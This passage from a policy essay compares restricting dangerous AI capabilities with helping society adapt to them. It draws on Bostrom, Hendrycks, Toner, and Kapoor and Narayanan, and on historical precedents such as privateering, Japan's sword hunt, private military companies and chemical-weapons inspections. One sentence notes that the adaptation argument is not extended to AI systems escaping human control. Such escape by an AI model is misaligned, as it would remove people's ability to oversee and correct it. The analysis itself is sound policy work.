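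Bostrom concludes that a general defence would need policing able to intercept people before they act. He illustrates this with a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck, which streams video and sound to machines that scan for signs of an attack. He says almost nothing about the system's drawbacks but warns readers not to infer that they are small. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, replied that he doubted the world was becoming more vulnerable in this way, and stressed the dangers of relying too much on governance.

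Bostrom has more modest proposals for particular threats. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. Researchers and funders could also delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. This would help even if every technology is eventually developed, because a vaccine could be ready before the pathogen it protects against.

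*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. It proposes letting a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restricting it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. It places AI help with pathogens and with attacks on critical infrastructure in the second category. A pathogen copies itself while scientists are still looking for a treatment. Infrastructure is slow to receive software fixes ("patch lag") because operators can't easily stop a water plant to update its software, and the company that wrote the software may no longer exist.

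Hendrycks and colleagues propose a plan to keep dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would track advanced chips and prevent smuggling, as they do with enriched uranium. Developers would protect model weights from theft, screen users and block dangerous requests. Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that AI companies could keep their weights from a superpower, and they warn that trying would drive away many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on.

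The case for tracking chips relies partly on a correlation of over 95% between a model's training compute and its capability. That correlation supports controls on who can build the most capable models. It gives much weaker support to controls meant to keep any particular capability from terrorists, because the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling, and someone who downloads a model needs none of the training compute.

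### Adaptation buffers

Toner's reply, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, rests on the distinction between policies aimed at the frontier, wherever it is, and policies aimed at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox. Export controls may limit who can assemble hundreds of thousands of chips, but they won't stop someone from putting eight in a basement. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept shrinking. Inspectors would have started with enrichment plants and ended up investigating anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

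Toner accepts that terrorists will try to use AI and that a single attack could be catastrophic. She also disagrees with the many supporters of open-source AI who, she says, think the argument is over once restriction looks impractical. She treats the diffusion lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society knows roughly what is coming and can prepare. Hospitals could stockpile protective equipment, and infrastructure operators could rework their security. She offers these examples only as a sketch, because she isn't an expert in either field.

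Suppose the buffer between a capability's first appearance and its spread to many holders lasts L months, and defences take D months from that first appearance. Society is then exposed for D − L months, or not at all if L is larger. Toner writes that work that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. If L is 24 and D is 30, exposure lasts six months. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put publicly available models at most a few months behind the frontier. Reducing L to three months would extend the exposure to 27 months.

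Both could be right, because they describe different holders. The best published models need a cluster, and the same ability takes longer to fit on a laptop. The risk differs a good deal between the two cases. If each month of exposure carried a 2% chance of a successful attack, the total risk would be about 11% over six months and about 42% over 27 months.

A developer can shorten the exposure by delaying publication; a six-month delay adds six to L. Better forecasts also help, because Toner starts the buffer when people can clearly see a capability coming, which may be before any model has it. Defenders who start F months early reduce the exposure to D − L − F. She thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun when she wrote, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving such help.

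The formula is a simplification, because defences rarely arrive all at once. If operators secure their systems at an even pace over 30 months, and attackers get the capability after three, then 90% of systems are unprotected when the attacks become possible. Each month reduces that share, but an attacker who can scan for the weakest system still has a target until nearly the end of the 30 months.

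Threats can also overlap. If a new dangerous capability appears every 12 months and each takes 30 months to prepare for, defenders will usually be working on two or three at a time. Toner doubts that society would cope well if several arrived within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil. She also doesn't extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control, a problem society has no experience with.

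### Avoid, defend, remedy

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe what the work during those D months might involve. They divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restrictions act on the first two steps. Adaptation takes the capability and its spread as given and acts on the other three, by making dangerous use less likely (avoidance), making it less likely to succeed (defence), or limiting the damage when it does (remedy).

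One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing emails (fraudulent messages tailored to the recipient) to an arms manufacturer's staff. The company can avoid some attacks by making its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the threat of prosecution may deter others. To defend itself, it can train staff, install software that flags suspicious messages, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, each with a colleague's approval. If the criminal still gets in and sells weapon designs to a foreign government, false documents planted among the real ones make the purchase less useful. The manufacturer's government can also give engineers reasons not to work for the buyer, because designs are often of little use without people who know how to apply them.

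The effects of these measures multiply. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $2 million, for an expected loss of $10 million. If the company halves the number of attempts, the success rate and the cost of each success, the loss falls to $1.25 million, although each measure alone would only halve it. The calculation is less reassuring for a pandemic, because the remedy may come too late for most victims.

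Bernardi and colleagues do not claim that their suggested measures would work, and they acknowledge that society can be slow to respond. It took decades to act against smoking after the dangers were widely understood. If D is measured in decades, no plausible L is long enough. They recommend that developers release new systems in stages to give others more time, so even their adaptation framework relies on some restriction.

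Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should reserve "extraordinary" interventions for cases that meet a high bar. These interventions act on anticipated harm, restrict people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypass normal democratic procedures. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. Emergency orders that stop a company from releasing a model could have all three.

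Kapoor and Narayanan also think non-proliferation is brittle, because a single discovery that makes training much cheaper could defeat it and leave society unprepared. Resilience, their word for the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, spreads defences across many institutions. They cite fuzzers, programs that feed software random inputs until something breaks. For years, fuzzers have found flaws at a scale no human could match, and although anyone can download them, they became mainly a defensive tool. This is good evidence that resilience can work for companies with security teams, but weaker evidence that it can work for a small clinic. They also name hospitals, schools and small government agencies as poorly defended.

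The essay's explanation of why governments neglect resilience is perhaps the most awkward part for its own case. Building resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan consider the US federal government bad at all of this. Restricting a few companies is easier and puts the burden on the firms that create the risk. They still prefer to repair ordinary policymaking. But slow government makes D longer, so the weakness that makes restriction attractive to officials also makes adaptation less likely to be ready in time.

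### When defence never catches up

If an attack has no practical defence, D never ends and the buffer only postpones the danger. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable biology model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the problem to missile defence during the Cold War, when large investments failed to produce a reliable shield against nuclear weapons.

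Advocates of adaptation reply that there are defences against a pathogen other than a cure. As Kapoor and Narayanan note, an attacker with a recipe for a pathogen still has to obtain materials, get access to equipment and learn laboratory skills that are hard to pick up from instructions. Governments can screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials now, and these measures also work against attackers who don't use AI. This is a convincing reason to start with the physical obstacles to making a pathogen. But those obstacles may weaken if laboratory work becomes much easier, and purely digital attacks face fewer of them.

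Another reply is that defenders can use better models than attackers. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could look for software flaws before weaker models find them, or run many more copies of a model than an attacker can afford. This helps most against individuals and less against well-funded groups, whose models may be nearly as good. It also fails where defenders can find a flaw but can't install the fix, which is the patch-lag problem. If there is no defence, a longer L is still worth having because every month without an attack is a benefit. Toner accepts limited delays for this kind of reason, though she doubts that anyone can prolong them indefinitely.

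### Surveillance

Toner mainly objects that long-term non-proliferation would become more intrusive and less effective as the hardware needed for a dangerous capability shrank. Hendrycks and colleagues would direct their controls at chip sellers, data centres and AI companies, which is far less intrusive than putting cameras around people's necks. Those controls may be enough for a capability that needs a large cluster. Once the same capability fits on a home computer, the choice is between monitoring home computers and giving up the restriction. Hendrycks and colleagues do not specify in their plan the smallest amount of hardware the controls should cover.

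Adaptation can also involve surveillance. Pilz and colleagues point out that protecting people from AI-driven manipulation might mean monitoring private communications, and that automated cyberdefences might need access to sensitive networks. Bernardi and colleagues mention requiring social media users to prove that they are human. Screening DNA orders means checking who is buying what. These checks seem easier to limit than a search for every copy of a file, because they cover particular activities and can have narrow rules. But a society that adapted to many threats could end up with many such checks.

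### Who gains power

Restriction leaves the most capable systems with a few companies and the governments that supervise them. Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window" in which a few large organisations are well ahead, so regulators can concentrate on them and researchers have time to develop safety procedures. They caution that the same window lets small groups accumulate power. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that governments might acquire lasting authority over what people can build, publish and research. Their example is the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

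Bernardi and colleagues write that the benefits of publishing model weights include outside scrutiny, less concentrated markets and more widely distributed decision-making power. A newspaper or opposition party that holds its own model doesn't depend on a company or ministry that could cut off its access, and this independence is a check on whoever controls the leading systems.

It is a partial one, however. Holding the same model does not give people equal power, because a government with 100,000 chips can run far more copies of it than a citizen with one, and so get far more work out of it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect chips to become a main source of national power for this reason. Dispersal can also strengthen public authorities, such as the Chinese municipal bureau that profiled activists, against the people they watch.

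Hendrycks and colleagues also oppose concentrating the development of superintelligence in a single government project, arguing that rival states would sabotage it or be drawn into a dangerous escalation. They want several major powers, but not terrorists, to hold advanced AI. Licensing and identity checks would determine whether a small firm or a local hospital could legitimately hold it too, and whoever ran those checks would gain considerable power.

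### Whether to publish the weights

The dispute is most concrete when a developer decides whether to release a model. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist. They think publicly releasing a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing it, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to use such weapons. Pilz and colleagues would give the weights of advanced models only to vetted researchers, preserving some of the outside scrutiny that publication allows.

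Toner supports keeping new frontier models private and releasing comparable open ones months or years later. Kapoor and Narayanan are warier of formal limits. They accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and they consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time. But they think real enforcement would mean licensing models and restricting paid access as well as downloads, and they ask supporters of restriction where they would stop.

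A ban at the level of an expert virologist would set a limit, but it may already be too late. Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2025 that some leading systems, without their safeguards, outperformed experts on many virology tests. If open models follow within months, as Kapoor and Narayanan say, models with published weights may already have reached that level, at least on written tests. Such tests are a poor guide to whether a novice could carry out the laboratory work, so governments would need a better measure of that ability before they could agree on which models a ban covers.

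## How states dealt with dispersed armed force

The arguments for restriction and for adaptation both rest largely on forecasts, but attempts to control armed force have a long historical record. For centuries states shared armed force with shipowners, trading companies, villages, local militias and hired soldiers, and at various times they tried to license, supervise, buy out or disarm them. These cases show what an authority had to be able to observe, and what it had to offer or threaten, before each measure had much effect. There are too few cases to estimate a success rate, and historians know more about what officials ordered than about what people hid.

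### Privateers and the prize court

A privateer was a privately owned ship that a government had licensed to attack enemy trade. The licence, called a letter of marque, distinguished the ship's crew from pirates. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Letters of Marque and Reprisal (Part 1)* (2025), medieval monarchs issued these letters so that people wronged by foreigners could seize property in compensation. Governments later used them mainly to fight wars cheaply. Egloff's *Cybersecurity and the Age of Privateering* (2015) dates the first English privateering licences to 1243, when Henry III claimed half the profits.

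The savings from licensing privateers were large. Tabarrok and Nowrasteh (2015), in *Privateers! Their History and Future*, count around 700 licensed American privateers in the Revolutionary War, against about 100 ships in the official navy. The US Navy had eight seaworthy ships when the War of 1812 with Britain began. Privateers captured more than three times as many British vessels as the navy did in that war, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Letters of Marque and Reprisal (Part 2)* (2025).

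American officials could watch owners fit out a privateer in Baltimore but could not see what its crew did at sea, so most controls applied in port. Before sailing, the owners needed a commission and a bond of $5,000, or $10,000 if the crew numbered 150 or more. At least two guarantors with no stake in the voyage had to back the bond. After a capture, some of the privateer's men sailed the captured ship, or prize, to a friendly port without disturbing the cargo. A prize court there examined the ship's papers and questioned the people found on board. The court ordered an auction if the enemy owned the ship, and it could make the privateer's owners pay damages if the capture was unjustified.

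The courts did rule against captors. One rejected the first two American prizes of the War of 1812 because the captured ships' captains could not have known that war had begun.

The bond was probably a weaker safeguard than the need to go through the court to get paid. Tabarrok and Nowrasteh report that the owners of one successful privateer, the *Comet*, received an estimated $220,000 during the war, so even the larger bond would have been less than 5% of that. The owners also risked the ship, which cost about $25,000 to fit out and which a court could sell to pay a judgment. But privateers had a strong reason to go to court, because they couldn't lawfully sell captured cargo otherwise.

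Ransom let American privateers earn money without coming into port. A captured captain promised that his ship's owners would pay later, and sailed on with a pass that protected him from other American privateers. The captain of the *Comet* made at least four such deals, at $5,000 each. Both parties gained, but the American government did not, because the enemy ship went on carrying cargo. Parliament had made ransom promises unenforceable in Britain in 1782, but British merchants kept paying because courts in other countries would enforce them. Congress outlawed ransoms in 1813 and offered privateers half the value of any armed British vessel they destroyed. Tabarrok and Nowrasteh note that privateers were by then becoming more like government contractors.

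Licensing could also attract too many privateers. In 1758 Britain encouraged attacks on neutral ships carrying French colonial goods, and so many people took up privateering that the insurer Lloyd's complained. Egloff recounts that the government responded by setting a minimum vessel size, which kept out the smallest operators. Compute thresholds in AI law, by contrast, exempt the smallest models.

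Peace removed a privateer's lawful targets but left him with a ship, guns and a crew. Some privateers joined the navy and others turned pirate. Sir Walter Raleigh kept looting after England made peace with Spain, until James I had him executed. Britain eventually fought piracy with a combination of incentives to give up, naval attacks on pirate bases, and legal changes that closed colonial markets for stolen goods. It needed a combination because pirates could move. When the East India Company got naval protection against English-speaking pirates, the pirates sailed on to the Bahamas.

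### The ban of 1856

Privateering ended through a bargain at the peace conference after the Crimean War. France wanted protection for neutral trade in wartime, which Britain had long resisted, and was willing to give up privateering in return. Britain had the most merchant shipping to lose, and it worried that the large American merchant fleet could become raiders.

The first of the four short articles in the resulting Declaration of Paris abolishes privateering. The text, in the ICRC's *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law*, provides for no inspectors or penalties and binds only the states that join. Its practical force came from the parties' agreement not to receive privateers in their ports, which meant a captor would have to take every prize home to sell it. Egloff thinks this made privateering practically impossible.

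The United States did not join the ban on privateering. President Franklin Pierce feared that abolition would favour European powers with stronger navies, and his secretary of state, William Marcy, wrote that large standing forces were expensive and a danger to liberty. A poor naval power had good reason to think the ban favoured richer ones. A country or small firm that relies on open-weight models could object to a ban on publishing weights for much the same reason.

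The American position became awkward in 1861, when the Confederacy licensed privateers. The Union asked about joining the declaration, but war had already begun, and it could no longer give up rights on the Confederacy's behalf. The Union called the Confederate crews pirates, which the New York judge Charles Daly disputed in a letter described by the Library of Congress (2020). Whether the crews were lawful fighters or criminals depended on whether one recognised the government that had licensed them. Any licensing system for AI would have the same weakness when someone licensed by one government causes harm in another country.

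Even so, the rule spread well beyond its first signatories. According to a historical note on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, the United States announced in 1861, and again in the war with Spain in 1898, that it would respect the declaration's principles during the fighting, and virtually all states joined. Mexico was among the later ones. Its letter of adherence dates from February 1909, according to the treaty records of the British foreign ministry, the FCDO.

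Britain and France had not used privateers since the Napoleonic Wars, so the treaty was not the only cause of privateering's decline. Tabarrok and Nowrasteh point to two older causes. Better tax collection let states afford permanent navies, and warships became so much more capable than merchant ships that adding a few cannon to a merchant ship no longer produced a useful raider. The ban probably held partly because privateers were already becoming less useful. A dangerous AI capability may remain useful even when the leading developers have far more advanced systems.

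### Why states stopped licensing violence

The political scientist Janice Thomson, in *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994), argues that the division of the world into states that monopolise violence is modern rather than natural. Laboratorium's *A Few More Sovereignties* (2005) summarises her explanation. Governments could commission privateers without the upfront expense of raising a force, but private violence had unintended consequences, such as privateers turning pirate after a war. States therefore stopped using private violence and later suppressed what remained. They could agree that every raider was a criminal only after they had given up their own privateers.

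In a review of Thomson's book, David Strang (1994) points out that she leaves one cause implicit, the state's growing ability to maintain its own permanent forces. This matters for anyone drawing lessons from her account, because a state without a navy cannot easily give up privateers.

Mabee (2009), in *Pirates, Privateers and the Political Economy of Private Violence*, objects more deeply to Thomson's division of violence into state and non-state, because seventeenth-century kings treated their states almost as personal property and merchants routinely armed their own ships. In his view, private violence was useful to an economy in which trade and plunder overlapped. It lost legitimacy as navies began to protect merchant shipping, trade monopolies gave way, and capitalism developed. Mabee attributes less of the change to deliberate efforts by governments to bring force under their own control.

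Both explanations suggest that governments tolerate private force while it is useful to them. Egloff sees similar tolerance in cyberspace. When hackers attacked Estonia from Russian internet addresses in 2007, a legal-assistance treaty should have led Russia to share evidence, and he treats this kind of failure to cooperate as a usual sign of tacit support. A government that benefits from private AI-assisted hacking of its rivals may be slow to suppress it, at least until the hacking harms its own country.

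### Disarming Japan's villages

Toyotomi Hideyoshi's sword hunt of 1588 is the best-known early attempt to take weapons from a whole population. Hideyoshi, who had nearly finished unifying Japan after more than a century of civil war, forbade farmers to keep swords, bows, spears or firearms. He claimed in his order that armed farmers withheld taxes and plotted uprisings. He also promised that the metal would go into nails and bolts for a great Buddha hall, so that the farmers would benefit in the next life as well as this one.

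Local lords and their agents collected the weapons. Unlike most others who have tried to disarm a population, they had records of who worked each plot of farmland, because Hideyoshi was also surveying the land. Officials could hold a village responsible even if they couldn't search every house.

Toyotomi Hideyoshi's officials collected many swords after his 1588 edict, but they could count only what villages handed over. Many villages kept guns for hunting and for driving animals off their crops, and a century later the Tokugawa shogunate was still ordering surveys of village firearms. The lasting change was in who could wear weapons. A pair of swords became the mark of the samurai, who kept wearing them until the Meiji government banned most samurai from doing so in 1876.

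A rule about wearing swords is much easier to enforce than a rule about owning them, because anyone in the street can see a breach. The closest AI equivalent would cover open commercial use, such as a hosting service that sells unfiltered answers, but not what people keep on their own disks. The ban on wearing swords did little about guns kept in barns, and a rule on open commercial use would similarly do little about people who use a model secretly.

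### Federal money for state militias

The early United States wanted armed citizens but could not get them to a common standard. The Militia Act of 1792 required most free white men aged 18 to 45 to enrol in their state's militia and supply their own musket, bayonet and ammunition. Congress provided neither the weapons nor a federal penalty for ignoring the law. State officials were supposed to report how many men and arms they had, but the reports were patchy and the militias uneven. In the War of 1812, several New England governors refused to supply troops the president requested, and some New York militiamen would not cross the border into Canada.

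This arrangement lasted 111 years, until the Militia Act of 1903 offered federal money and equipment to the organised state militias, by then generally called the National Guard. In return, they had to match the regular army's organisation within five years, and their units had to drill at least 24 times a year, attend a summer camp and accept inspection by army officers. States kept their militias in peacetime, but a militia that fell short risked losing its federal support.

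The act influenced organisations that wanted something from the federal government. It did nothing about privately owned guns, and it left private armed companies to the states. In *Presser v. Illinois* (1886), the Supreme Court had allowed states to ban such companies from drilling or parading without a licence.

Conditional funding looks like the most promising of these precedents for local public bodies that run their own AI. A police force or public hospital usually depends on money from a higher level of government, which could make that money conditional on keeping logs, testing models and admitting inspectors. Private holders who need no grant have no reason to accept such conditions. The militia record also suggests that local bodies may widely ignore a national standard that comes without money or inspection, even when they have no objection to it.

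### Private military companies

Governments returned to hired force on a large scale in the 1990s and 2000s. The New York Review of Books recounts that Sierra Leone hired the South African firm Executive Outcomes in 1995, when rebels were advancing on its capital and the United Nations, Britain and the United States had declined to intervene. According to Tabarrok and Nowrasteh, the US Defense Department had 108,000 contractors and 65,700 troops in Afghanistan in March 2013, and 18,000 of the contractors were private security contractors.

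As the department's contracts in Iraq and Afghanistan multiplied, the number of staff monitoring them fell by a quarter, and by 2010 each government auditor was responsible for over $2 billion of private military contracts. Firms guarding supply convoys in Afghanistan paid insurgents not to attack them. It was easy to check that the supplies arrived, but some of the money may have gone to the enemy. Customers of a small AI reseller have much the same problem, because they can check the service they receive more easily than what the reseller does to provide it.

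In September 2008, a year after guards from the American firm Blackwater killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad, 17 states finalised the Montreux Document. It sets out how existing international law applies to private military companies and lists good practices for governments, such as licensing firms and checking their records before hiring them. More than 50 states now support it, but it is not a treaty and creates no new legal duties.

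A code of conduct for private security companies followed in 2010. In 2013 governments, companies and civil society groups set up an association in Geneva to certify members, monitor them and handle complaints, with expulsion as the heaviest penalty. Several hundred companies had signed the code by then, but far fewer joined the association, which charged its members fees and scrutinized them.

Expulsion hurts a firm only if its customers care about membership. Some government buyers have made membership a condition of contracts, and Switzerland requires security companies that work abroad from its territory to join the code. But Russia has not endorsed the Montreux Document, and the Wagner Group, which fought for Russian interests in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries, stayed outside the system. In June 2023 it rebelled against its sponsor and sent an armed column towards Moscow.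 An association of AI hosts could likewise expect to have a useful effect on companies that sell to cautious buyers, but almost no effect on a host whose customers want fewer restrictions.

### China's warlords

In the decade after President Yuan Shikai died in 1916, China had a central government that foreign powers recognised but that did not control most of the country's soldiers. In practice, the soldiers answered to provincial commanders, who paid them from local taxes, railway income and opium. The government knew about these armies but lacked the money and loyal troops to control them. It often gave official titles to commanders it could not remove, but licensing them in this way only recognised the power they already held.

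From 1919 to 1929, the United States, Britain, Japan and other powers tried to restrict the supply of arms to China with an embargo. Arms still got through because some exporting countries never joined and the parties disagreed about what the embargo covered. Several warlords also made weapons in their own arsenals. Chip export controls could fail in the same two ways, if countries outside the agreement keep selling chips or the target country learns to make its own.

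The Nationalists under Chiang Kai-shek formally reunited China in 1928, after defeating some warlords and absorbing others. Absorption was quick, but it left commanders with their armies largely intact. When Chiang tried to shrink the regional armies the next year, several commanders rebelled even though their forces were officially part of the national army, and in 1930 they fought a major war against him. A local authority with its own AI system, data and technical staff might likewise be formally part of the state but disobey it when their interests diverge.

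### Ships, swords and files

Most of these instruments depended on the people who held the force needing something physical. Privateers needed a port and a buyer, warlords needed cash for their soldiers, and state militias wanted rifles. Someone who runs a downloaded model needs only electricity and a computer. Hosts and resellers also need customers, payment services and large numbers of chips, so licensing and inspection fit them better.

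Using force at sea also required a crew, and any member might report a crime. If each of 150 crew members independently has a 1% chance of reporting one, the formula used earlier for covert projects gives a 78% chance of at least one report. Prize courts used a similar effect when they questioned everyone on a captured ship. A person who uses an AI model instead of a crew leaves no crew to question, and states can't use pardons to break up a group of model copies as they could a crew.

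The most serious difference between swords and AI models is that models can be copied. If Hideyoshi's agents collected 90% of 10,000 swords, 1,000 remained, and making more took iron, skill and time. If a government erased 90% of 10,000 copies of a model, any of the remaining 1,000 holders could restore the full number within days. Partial disarmament therefore still reduced the number of armed farmers, whereas partial deletion mainly inconveniences people who don't know where to find another copy. Chips are more like swords, since seizing one leaves its owner with less computing power.

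American legislators are trying to adapt privateering to computer networks. Senator Mike Lee's 2026 bill, the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act*, would let the president license private hackers to disrupt foreign cybercriminals and seize their assets. License holders would have to post a bond, keep a log for at least five years and avoid knowingly targeting Americans. A 2025 House bill, described in heise online's *Cyber pirates*, would use letters of marque against overseas scam operations.

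The Senate bill has no equivalent of the prize court, so no judge would have to decide whether seized cryptocurrency belonged to the designated criminal before the licence holder was rewarded. Nor could anyone sue a holder over acts that the licence expressly authorised. The bill revives the bond but not the court procedure, which probably did more to keep privateers honest. A log helps only if someone independent reads it, and a hacker can alter a log more easily than a captain could silence a captured crew. Neal (2025), in *Pirates, Privateers, and Cartels*, warns that new letters of marque could cause unintended escalation, and Aspen Digital objects that a system designed for wooden ships is poorly suited to the speed and opacity of cyber conflict.

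### The monopoly of force in arguments about AI

In 1919 the sociologist Max Weber described the state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. Some writers on AI use this idea to argue that governments cannot leave the most powerful systems in private hands. The economics writer Noah Smith applies the idea to Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War over limits on military use of its models in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (Noahpinion, 2026).

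Smith argues that if a private militia can defeat a state, that state can no longer make laws or protect anyone. This is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs or tanks with working main guns. Leaders of AI companies expect their systems to become as powerful as nuclear weapons. If they are right, Smith concludes, no government will let a company keep full control of such a system, and if several companies did keep full control, "warlords" would rule the world. He quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who finds it intolerable for the United States to let an independent power structure develop that seeks to escape US control.

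The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Smith also quotes, accepts that a private firm probably should not dictate policy to the military, but he thinks the government should simply have cancelled the contract. By threatening to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, officials told every company that the state would ruin its business if it refused their terms. Ball sees this as an attack on private property itself. His objection is compatible with public control of dangerous technology through law, but not through threats against one company.

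Weber's definition is also less restrictive than Smith's conclusion suggests. A state can keep its monopoly while private people use force, for example in self-defence, as long as the state permits it. In theory, privateering worked this way for six centuries. The historical cases suggest that a government has several options short of seizing the technology, but for each one it must be able to find the holder and withdraw permission.

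The argument applies much less directly to thousands of small holders, since none of them rivals the army. Smith treats them separately, and there he worries that an angry teenager could use an AI agent to obtain a lethal virus. He asks why AI agents should face fewer controls than guns. One serious answer he gives is that society allows cars, which people can also use to kill, because controlling them as tightly as guns would devastate the economy, and AI agents may bring comparable benefits. But he suspects the real reason for the lack of controls is that nobody has yet used an agent for a major attack.

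## What chemical, genetic, financial and encryption controls achieved

Governments already oversee toxic chemicals, made-to-order DNA and bank accounts, which many private parties hold for good reasons but a few could use to do serious harm. The US government treated strong encryption the same way in the 1990s. Most available figures measure oversight activity, such as plants visited or reports filed. Nobody can count the attacks these controls prevented, so failures and outside tests tend to be better evidence of how well the controls work.

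### Five thousand chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons in 193 member states while allowing the civilian chemical industry to operate. It lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers agents such as sarin that have almost no use except as weapons. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with modest commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry uses in bulk. The treaty also covers "other chemical production facilities", which make ordinary organic chemicals but could in principle switch to making more dangerous ones.

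Each member state finds the plants on its own territory and declares them every year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describes a national authority that contacts about 350 organisations a year. Companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals must give it information and let international inspectors in. Anyone who makes, possesses or uses the most toxic ones needs a licence.

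The 2024 figures below come from OPCW (2025), and the 2025 figures come from OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

| Class of plant | Open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspected in 2024 | Share inspected in 2024 | Inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 |
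| Other production facilities | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 130 |
| All | 5,072 | 200 | 4% | 200 |

Inspectors go most often to the plants whose chemicals are closest to weapons use. They choose Schedule 2 sites according to the risk each poses, and they choose Schedule 3 and other facilities at random, with weights that spread the visits across countries. Once a site that falls into more than one class has been visited under any of them, it counts as already inspected, which lowers its chance of another visit.

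At the 2024 rate, each of the 4,441 ordinary plants would be inspected about once every 32 years, or a 3% chance each year. Whether that deters an owner depends on how much the owner could lose. For the small AI reseller in the earlier example, a breach remained profitable until the chance of detection reached 15%. A chemical company that would lose a $100 million plant faces an expected loss of $3 million a year at a 3% chance of inspection, provided inspectors would recognise a violation. Infrequent random inspections may therefore deter large firms but have almost no effect on small ones.

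In 2024 the inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", their term for unresolved doubts about compliance. Eleven visits raised issues that needed further attention, 108 led to requests for fuller declarations, and three plants turned out not to qualify for inspection. Inspectors took samples on only six visits. These results are decent evidence that declared plants are mostly what their owners claim.

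It is weaker evidence about where the chemicals go afterwards. Members' declarations for 2023 covered 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold, and 567 (70%) of them showed discrepancies. Most of these are probably paperwork errors, but a real diversion would be hard to pick out among them. OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* claims that verification ensures nobody diverts listed chemicals for illicit use, but these figures don't support a claim that strong.

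The number of inspections has also fallen. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic and 80 in 2021. It plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but the director-general warned in March 2026 that travel costs, insecurity and restrictions in some countries might make the 2026 plan unworkable. Late payments by member states forced the OPCW to draw €3 million from its reserves in 2025.

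### Weapons nobody declared

The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo made sarin in the early 1990s, before the Chemical Weapons Convention was in force and when no Japanese law specifically banned making it. The group had around 10,000 members in Japan, plenty of money and several trained chemists. It bought chemicals through companies it controlled and built a production plant at its compound near Mount Fuji.

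In June 1994 members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people. Neighbours of the group's compound complained of fumes the following month, and police later found traces of sarin production in the soil there. A newspaper reported the finding on January 1, 1995. Police were preparing a raid when members released sarin on the Tokyo subway on March 20, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands.

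The clues came from a leak and the first attack, and the police still took months to act. Dozens of members knew something about the programme, but loyalty and fear kept them quiet, so a formula that treats them as independent potential informants would have greatly overestimated the chance that one would inform. The group had money, staff and a dedicated building, but practical difficulties kept it from the mass production it had planned, and the sarin it used in Tokyo was impure.

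The Convention would have helped in some ways, because it obliges members to outlaw private production of chemical weapons and monitor trade in their ingredients. A supplier or customs officer might then have questioned Aum's purchases. But routine inspections cover only declared plants, and Aum would not have declared its own. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member country, though none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

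Another private group used chemical weapons after the Convention took effect. OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Islamic State units shelled the Syrian town of Marea with sulfur mustard in September 2015. A field hospital treated 55 casualties. Syria had joined the treaty two years earlier, but its government had little ability to inspect territory held by an armed enemy.

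The Syrian government was also hiding weapons of its own. It amended its original declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four laboratories and activities involving six chemical agents. Of the 26 problems that inspectors identified in its declarations, 19 were still unresolved in March 2026. Over 100 locations may have been involved, and inspectors visited 20 in the year after the regime fell.

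Even a cooperative government can lose track of what it holds. In January 2026 an OPCW team went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might count as chemical weapons. The inspectors had asked for the cylinders to stay in place, but Syrian officials at the base said they were gone. The next day, officials said the cylinders had reportedly ended up at a scrapyard a month earlier.

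### Screening orders for DNA

DNA synthesis has far fewer suppliers to watch. Many thousands of laboratories order DNA by sending a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. Most of these orders go to a few dozen firms. A careful supplier compares the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order.

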